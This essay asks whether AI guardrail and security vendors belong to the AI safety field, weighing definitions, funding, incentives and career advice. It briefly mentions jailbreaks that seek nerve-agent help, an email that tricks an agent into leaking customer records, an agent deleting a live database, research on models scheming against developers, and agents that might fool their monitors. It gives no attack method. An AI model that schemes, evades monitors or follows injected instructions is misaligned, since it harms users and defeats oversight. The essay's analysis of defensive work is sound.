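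HiddenLayer's page doesn't meet the first condition, because its claims would be the same if "safety" were replaced with "no toxic replies or leaked records". Fiddler AI's bold claim for runtime guardrails after the Hugging Face attack comes closer, but the charge isn't proven there either, because some runtime controls might have helped. Fiddler was wrong to make the claim without a test of its product.

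Gray Swan is harder to judge because its work for laboratories does concern frontier models. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people accept work as safety research because a well-known safety team produced it. Gray Swan's launch announcement relied on its founders' reputations in much the same way. A buyer should judge its guardrail, like any other vendor's, by independent tests.

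### What people think AI safety means

Surveys should be able to detect whether vendors' language has changed what the public understands by "AI safety", but the available ones cover other questions. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) grouped the views of a sample of Americans into 86 fears and 75 hopes. Participants worried about misinformation, especially deepfakes, and about AI's energy use and its effect on intellectual property. They weren't asked what "AI safety" meant to them, so their answers don't show whether they associate the phrase with content filters.

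*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Many experts evidently know little about the research on extreme risk, but nothing in the survey suggests that vendors are the cause.

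Researchers could test the word's effect directly and cheaply by showing one group a vendor's page as written and another the same page with "safety" replaced by the specific harms, then asking both whether the product would help prevent a biological attack. They would need about 350 people in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 40% answering yes. Security chiefs and legislative staff make the decisions, so running the experiment separately on each would be more useful than running it on the general public.

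### Whether the label gives false reassurance

A misunderstanding does most damage if someone drops a better protection because of it. Suppose a hospital's agent could cause a severe accident. Strict permission limits would cut that risk by 80%, and a filter would cut whatever risk remained by 10%. If every hospital has the limits, adding the filter helps a little. But some hospitals might decide that "AI safety" is now taken care of and never set the limits. The filter increases the total risk once the share of such hospitals exceeds:

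x = f(1 − g) / (g(1 − f))

Here f is the reduction from the filter and g is the reduction from the limits. With the figures above, x is about 2.8%, or one hospital in 36. The numbers are invented, but very little false confidence is needed to cancel the benefit of any weak protection that might displace a strong one.

There is little evidence that this happens to buyers. Customers quoted on WitnessAI's website are pleased about compliance, privacy and being able to see how staff use AI. The vendor chose those quotations, but they suggest that customers are thinking about ordinary losses. Palo Alto Networks' warning about a "false sense of security" concerned attacks on companies, so it doesn't show that anyone thinks a guardrail protects against catastrophes.

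Officials could make the mistake when they write forms for suppliers. According to the tool directory's entry on Gray Swan, many enterprises now require AI safety when they buy software. If a government form asked only whether a supplier had "AI safety controls", a supplier with just a profanity filter could answer yes. Officials could avoid this by naming the harms on the form and asking for test results on each. California's law offers some protection because it puts its duties on frontier developers, who can't meet them by pointing to a filter that a customer bought.

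### How the label inflates spending on safety

A companion article by New Market Pitch counts investment in all these kinds of company as AI safety funding. Seven of the funding rounds it dates to the first half of 2026 total $568 million.

| Company | Business | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Ranks models by users' votes | $150 million |
| Goodfire | Studies what happens inside models | $150 million |
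| Braintrust | Monitors the quality of AI applications | $80 million |
| Arcade.dev | Controls what agents can access | $60 million |
| WitnessAI | Secures companies' use of AI | $58 million |
| Gray Swan | Attacks and protects models and agents | $40 million |
| Fiddler AI | Monitors AI applications | $30 million |

Goodfire and Gray Swan have the clearest connection to frontier risk and account for $190 million, a third of the total. Including Arcade.dev, because permission limits also restrain misaligned agents, raises the share to 44%. Both shares are generous, since part of each company's money will pay for sales staff and ordinary business products. Adding the $30 billion that Anthropic announced in February would make the total 54 times as large, though much of that money will go to building more capable models.

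An inflated total for safety funding matters if a foundation or government relies on it, for example by cutting research grants because private investors seem to be paying for the work. There is no clear public example of this. Anyone who publishes such a total can easily reduce the risk by listing the companies it includes. Gartner's forecast avoids the problem by describing its category as spending on securing AI.

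### Money, recruits and credibility with business

The shared label might also help the field. New Market Pitch argues that AI safety is easiest to sell as security, because security chiefs already have budgets and know how to buy protection. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that Gray Swan has more than 20 customers, including laboratories and large enterprises. Income from a customer such as a bank could help pay for researchers and attack tools that the company also uses on frontier models, though its accounts aren't public.

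But vendors don't seem to need the word "safety" to raise money. Noma, which described its business as security, raised $100 million in July 2025, two and a half times what Gray Swan raised the following May. New Market Pitch concludes that investors favour products that help companies use AI. Money invested for that reason will go mainly to problems companies already have, and laboratories, governments or donors would still need to pay for research on misaligned frontier systems.

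The same commercial pressure affects organisations that began by studying extreme risks. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, said in January 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and start a product team that would first work on monitoring agents. Customers could give Apollo income and many more agents to observe, but they could also draw its researchers towards the failures that customers pay to prevent. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

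Recruitment is the most promising benefit and the least documented. Gray Swan says more than 23,000 people have taken part in finding attacks for it, and some of them may go on to test frontier safeguards for a living. The company could find out by asking past contestants where they work, and laboratories and government institutes could count how many of their testers started in Gray Swan's contests.

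## Should these vendors count as part of the AI safety field?

Someone who learned to break models in Gray Swan's contests and now tests a bank's chatbot might say she works in AI safety. Some researchers would agree, and others would call her job cybersecurity. The label matters because foundations, career advisers and governments use it when deciding whom to fund, recommend or consult.

### The same guardrail under four definitions

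Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a number calculated from the text, so that Bob notices if noise has changed anything. The checksum doesn't help against Eve, who rewrites the message and recalculates the number. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Because accidents and attacks require different tools, the researchers want funders and policymakers to treat them as separate problems.

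Guardrails can fall under both safety and security. Lin and colleagues class content filters as safety tools, but defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks as security. HiddenLayer's product filters content and defends against these attacks.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety, which protects the outside world from the AI system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. An attacker who breaks into a system can make it harm other people, so safety often requires security. Qi, Huang and colleagues add that a filter may reduce accidental harm even if attackers can bypass it, so testers should measure its effect on accidental harm separately from its resistance to attack.

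Critics of jailbreak research have long complained that the bomb-making advice people extract from models is too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that breaking a guardrail is a security failure whatever the model then writes, and that studying such failures early prepares defenders for more capable models. The complaint has weakened since 2024, because Anthropic now judges that some of its models could help people make known weapons if the safeguards failed. The reply supports research on stronger guardrails, but it doesn't show that adding another guardrail to a shop's chatbot makes the public safer.

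Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define safety more broadly in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and define security separately as resilience to technical interference. Almost any guardrail would count as safety by this definition. However, the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI and leaves out privacy and bias, which the 2025 edition included. Much of what vendors sell is therefore outside the report's scope, even though it meets the definition of safety.

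Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match people at almost all mental work. The paper covers only "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", which excludes most of the losses that buyers of LLM security products worry about.

The table applies each definition to four things a guardrail might stop.

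| What the guardrail stops | Was the harm intended? | What needs protection? | Could it cause any harm? | Could it harm humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insulting reply to an ordinary customer | Safety | Safety | Safety | Outside |
| A jailbreak that seeks help making a nerve agent | Security | Both | Safety | Inside |
| An email that tricks an agent into leaking customer records | Security | Both | Both | Outside |
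| An agent deleting a live database with no attacker involved | Safety | Safety | Safety | Outside |

Sorting by intent helps an engineer choose tools, but it would be a strange way to choose what to fund, because it puts an insulting reply under safety and help with making a nerve agent under security. The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treated it as a neighbouring field concerned with unintended harm. That would have excluded a filter against weapons requests, which the 2026 definition would include. It would be better to decide whether a vendor belongs by how its work affects the most serious risks.

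### Two tests of what a company contributes

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research. Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, sets out when a commercial product deserves to count as AGI safety work. He published the essay in January 2026 to accompany Apollo's move into products, so he was defending his own decision. By AGI he means AI that can do research projects that would take a human expert at least six months. He says a product should:

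- speed up AGI safety work directly, and more than it speeds up other AI development;
- come with a clear reason to expect it to help with AGI-level systems;
- make frontier agents safer to use;
- improve frontier safety whenever the company improves the product for its customers;
- make a profit.

The organisers of a 2024 hackathon for AI safety start-ups thought a company would do good if its profit motive lined up completely with improving safety, it had a deep technical background, and it didn't compete with the laboratories trying to build AGI. Lakera was their first example of a start-up working to secure AI models, though they acknowledged that such companies differ in how much they help to contain superintelligent systems.

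The table applies both lists to four kinds of business. The first five rows are Hobbhahn's requirements and the last three are the hackathon organisers' conditions.

| Condition | Input and output filters | Attack testing | Runtime monitoring of agents | Testing for laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AGI safety work | No | If laboratories use the results | If safety researchers can study the records | Yes |
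| Clear reason to expect help with AGI | Weak | Plausible for new attack methods | Plausible, unless the agent can fool the monitor | Yes |
| Makes frontier agents safer | Somewhat, against hijacking | If someone fixes the flaws | Yes | Yes, through the laboratory's safeguards |
| Serving customers better improves frontier safety | Rarely | When laboratories are the customers | Unproven | Mostly |
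| Makes a profit | Strong demand, profits unclear | Strong demand, profits unclear | Growing demand, profits unclear | Few customers, profits unclear |
| Profit motive fully lined up with safety | No | No | No | No |
| Deep technical background | Varies | Varies | Varies | Usually |
| Doesn't compete with AGI laboratories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No kind of business meets the condition about profit, because "completely" is too strict. Even a firm like Irregular, whose customers want accurate tests, depends on the laboratories it judges. Hobbhahn asks only that the incentives be close enough, which is a more useful standard because companies can meet it to different degrees.

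Filters do worst, and Hobbhahn comes close to saying so. He compares problems with large commercial demand, such as leaks of private data and jailbreaks, with the problem of a laboratory's own AI scheming against it. "In many ways, I think these problem spaces don't overlap," he writes. He sees two kinds of exception. Some technical advances, such as a reliable way to read a model's internal workings, would help with both. In other cases, the solution to the ordinary problem also works on the extreme one. His example is access control, which restrains both a dishonest employee and a misaligned model. Access control is also among the functions that transferred best when the attacker was removed.

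Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is the most promising product, but he says nobody has yet verified this in practice. The companies he names as fitting his idea are Goodfire, Irregular, Gray Swan and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops standards and insurance for AI risks. Of the four, only Gray Swan also sells guardrails to ordinary companies, and he describes its work as a mix of attack testing and computer security. He doesn't present the list as complete, so a vendor's absence is little evidence that it doesn't fit.

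His case depends on AGI being a scaled-up version of current models. If it is, tools built and tested on today's agents should still be useful. He accepts that someone who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject the idea. That person would have little reason to count any of these four businesses as working on misalignment, although attack testing could still help against misuse.

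### How customers change a company's work

Hobbhahn mainly worries that a company will get "pulled sideways" by its income, away from the work that reduces risk. A firm might start by selling safety tests to laboratories and find that they pay more for capability tests or training material. Or it might find too few laboratories to support its business, and start selling ordinary companies products that have no clear use at the frontier.

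Hobbhahn had made the same point in 2023, replying for Apollo to a more optimistic post by the founder Eric Ho, who now runs Goodfire. *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* argued that many start-ups would have to begin with short-term safety problems, which would put them in a position to work on long-term risks later. Hobbhahn described a company that sets out to evaluate the most advanced models, finds that only a few organisations build them, and sees many customers with ordinary systems who are willing to pay. He added that each step away from the mission would be easy to justify at the time.

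The worry about mission drift applies to companies that began with extreme risks in mind, such as Gray Swan and Apollo, but not to HiddenLayer, which never claimed to have that mission.

Apollo is now a test of Hobbhahn's own argument. Apollo Research (2026) announced new governance rules meant to hold the company to its mission, and *Apollo's product vision* (2026) promises tools designed for the latest frontier systems. By October, the company was developing Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, and had run pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI (Apollo Research, *AI Agent Monitoring*). In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo's staff attacked Codex auto-review, which checks a coding agent's actions, and found vulnerabilities that the two companies are working to reduce. The finding matters because OpenAI had said after the Hugging Face attack that an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous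 actions.

So far, Apollo's product work has stayed closely tied to the AI labs. Outsiders could track whether that changes if Apollo published how much of its staff time and income frontier work accounts for each year. Gray Swan could publish the same figures.

Opinions differ on how often safety companies drift from their mission. In a LessWrong exchange about *AI safety needs startups*, a critic wanted any new safety company to clear "a very high bar", because earlier plans to combine safety with profit had failed. Another participant replied that there were too few examples to call this a pattern, and that Anthropic was the strongest example. Anthropic trains frontier models, so its history is weak evidence of what happens to a company that sells monitors.

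A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay thought founders worry too much about drift, arguing that many successful start-ups change direction at least once. A safety-minded founder could therefore first build whatever sells, then return a year later with more money and a larger team to build something that matters more for safety. That could work, but only if the founder still wants to return and the investors who backed the first product agree to the second. In his 2023 reply, Hobbhahn warned about such investors and about employees who only want to ship products.

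### What people on LessWrong disagreed about

In 2025, a founder who works at Coordinal Research, which aims to automate safety research, opened a LessWrong discussion titled *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* The founder complained of getting opposite reactions to the same idea, sometimes from the same person a month apart. One typical reaction to a company that works on jailbreaks was that the problem "will just get solved at some point" and that working on it misses the core of alignment.

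The prediction that jailbreaks will get solved looks poor so far, because UK AISI has broken every system it has tested. The other half of the objection is sound, since resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence of what a model will do when nobody is attacking it. But misalignment is only one route to catastrophe. For someone who also cares about weapons and cyberattacks, how well a laboratory's models resist jailbreaks is an important part of safety.

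Other commenters were more favourable. One wrote that Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which also does attack testing, "seem to be doing great work in improving jailbreak robustness". Another listed Gray Swan among companies that do good on balance, along with Goodfire and others working on interpretability, alignment, evaluation or security. Neither commenter offered measurements, so the contest data that laboratories received are better evidence in Gray Swan's favour than this praise.

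Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thinks almost all start-ups are good for the world, and that the harmful ones are mainly those that try to build very powerful AGI or speed up AI research. He gave Midjourney, which generates images, as an example of a company that is probably fine. Someone objected that he had avoided the question of which start-ups are good for AI safety. The reply was that not everything people do has to be good for AI safety, since most companies help by solving ordinary problems.

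A harsher critic first claimed that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies that build general-purpose frontier models. The critic thought companies that provide a narrow, useful service and have almost no chance of speeding up AGI were probably good on balance.

Most guardrail vendors can fairly be described as ordinary security companies. A company that stops criminals from stealing a hospital's patient records does valuable work, and it doesn't need to reduce the risk of extinction to justify itself. Much of the argument about whether vendors belong in the AI safety field would disappear if both sides accepted that ordinary security is worthwhile but is a different job from reducing catastrophic AI risk.

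### If companies would buy these products anyway

Companies already spend heavily on securing AI. If they will buy guardrails whatever the safety field does, then a donor who funds a vendor, or a safety researcher who joins one, may change very little. A simple formula shows what this depends on:

added benefit = B × D + (B − b) × (H − D)

Suppose a new company's product prevents B incidents a year for H years. Without that company, a rival would have appeared after D years and prevented b incidents a year. If B is 10 and H is 5, the product prevents 50 incidents. The table shows how many of those the founder can take credit for.

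| What would have happened otherwise | D | b | Incidents prevented because of the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good product is already on sale | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| An equally good product appears six months later | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| An equally good product appears two years later | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| A product half as good appears six months later | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| A product half as good appears two years later | 2 | 5 | 35 |

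Hobbhahn replies that markets often have to be created, and that customers may be willing to pay for something years before anyone sells it, which makes D large in the formula. He also thinks that a company with no interest in extreme risks would build a worse product, because the people who understand those risks mostly work at nonprofits or frontier laboratories, and because a company has to prepare for a catastrophe before any customer has suffered one. This makes b small.

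The first part of Hobbhahn's reply doesn't support the case for ordinary filters, because their market already exists. Monitoring business agents isn't neglected either, since a $1 million grant would have added only 1% to the money Noma raised six months before his essay. His argument is stronger for tools that catch misaligned models inside laboratories, because those tools have very few possible customers.

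The second part is somewhat persuasive even for filters. Buyers rarely ask for protection against weapons requests, so a founder who worries about those requests might add a filter category that a purely commercial vendor would leave out. The benefit would still be small in most applications, because people seeking help with weapons can go elsewhere.

AI safety has a greater shortage of researchers than of money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of people and organisations in the field, estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time-equivalent staff. If 30 of them left to build prompt filters for vendors, the field would lose 5% of its technical staff, though the vendors could probably have hired from the much larger pool of security engineers. The field would gain if someone moved from a vendor to a laboratory's safeguards team.

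These products might also increase risk by making AI easier to sell. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay, who was considering building safety monitors, worried that they would mainly make AI more reliable for business and so make frontier models more profitable to develop. The commenter proposed asking whether an AI company that cared about safety only when it was profitable would build the same thing. In reply, someone involved in Apollo's decision agreed that good monitors would make commercial applications more effective but thought they were unlikely to push the frontier forward.

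Investors present the same effect as an advantage. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, compares AI safety companies with the cybersecurity industry, which he says made the internet economy possible by giving people reason to trust it. Whether this is good for safety depends on two numbers. If a product cuts the harm from each use of AI by r and increases the amount of use by g, total harm changes by a factor of:

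(1 + g) × (1 − r)

If guardrails cut the harm from each use of AI by 20% (r = 20%), total harm rises when they increase use by more than 25% (g > 25%). Nobody has measured g. It must be tiny for any one vendor, since companies were adopting AI quickly before most of them had bought such products, but it could be larger for the whole industry. Guardrails also have little effect on the harm from models inside laboratories, so any extra investment they attract there would come without a matching reduction in harm.

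### What membership decides in practice

Directories influence whom newcomers and donors hear about. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes organisations that focus on AGI safety research or contribute significantly to it. It lists Gray Swan and another vendor, Virtue AI, under "AI security", with three full-time workers each. Counting only three people makes sense for a company that also has a sales team, if those three do the safety research. But the figure may be a rough guess, since several other small organisations are also listed with three.

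*Map of AI Safety v2*, a widely used map from AISafety.com, sorts its entries into 16 categories, nearly all of them for kinds of research, policy work, support or media. A vendor would most naturally qualify through its published research. The map also has a category for "capabilities research", so being listed doesn't mean that an organisation makes AI safer.

Commercial lists are far more inclusive. New Market Pitch puts Lakera in two of its AI safety categories, security platforms and guardrails, and puts HiddenLayer, WitnessAI and Noma in security platforms.

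Public funders have sometimes separated AI safety from security in their rules. Qi and colleagues point out that a United States National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a separate programme to defend AI against such attacks, so a scientist working on jailbreaks would have had to apply there. This division is harmless as long as somebody funds each side. But if every safety funder left attacks to the security funders, and those funders supported only work with military or commercial uses, research on weapons misuse could end up with no sponsor.

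Ralston's Safe AI Fund defines the field broadly. It invests in companies building what he calls guardrails for AI, including the AI Underwriting Company, which Hobbhahn also counts, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which protects small businesses from digital attacks. Chimera would probably fail Hobbhahn's test, because protecting small businesses doesn't obviously make frontier systems safer. Ralston himself writes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address existential threats from misaligned systems, and that this work needs public money. A donor who aims to prevent catastrophe should be stricter than a fund seeking financial returns, which can reasonably back both companies.

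Hobbhahn suggests that a funder could delay choosing between an investment and a donation by paying researchers to spend six months finding out whether their work would make a good safety product. If it would, they start a public benefit corporation and the money becomes an investment; otherwise, they start a nonprofit and the money becomes a donation. This would suit a team that has a new kind of monitor and doesn't yet know who will buy it. An established vendor already knows who its customers are, so a donor would do better to pay it for a specific piece of public work, such as an independent test of how its filter handles weapons requests.

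A loose label could do the most lasting damage in career advice, because a person may spend years in the wrong job. The adviser 80,000 Hours runs a job board that describes its positions as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career." *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises the board for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying this gives readers the impression that taking such a role will improve AI safety. Listing a vendor's jobs could give the same impression. At Gray Swan, breaking frontier models before their release is a very different job from selling the company's guardrail to insurers, so an adviser should recommend particular roles. A job in ordinary AI security can also teach skills that laboratories need, and this is a good reason to take one if the adviser is clear that the benefit comes later.

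Including vendors in policy discussions raises a different problem, because they have both useful knowledge and something to sell. Eighteen companies reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for industry. They included IBM and Microsoft, which sell guardrails among many other things, but not Lakera, HiddenLayer, WitnessAI, Noma or Gray Swan. Irregular's Dan Lahav and Apollo's Hobbhahn were informal reviewers. This pattern fits the tests by effect quite well, though the organisers may simply have invited people they knew, and some vendors may have declined.

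Leaving vendors out entirely would be a mistake. Qi and colleagues warn that academics may call for "AI safety" rules, assuming these cover attacks, while officials who usually separate safety from security write rules that don't. A vendor that sees thousands of real prompt injections a month could catch that omission, but it would also profit from a rule requiring every company to buy a guardrail. Officials can ask vendors which attacks they see and which defenses work, require them to disclose what they sell, and get independent advice on whether the law should make anyone buy it.
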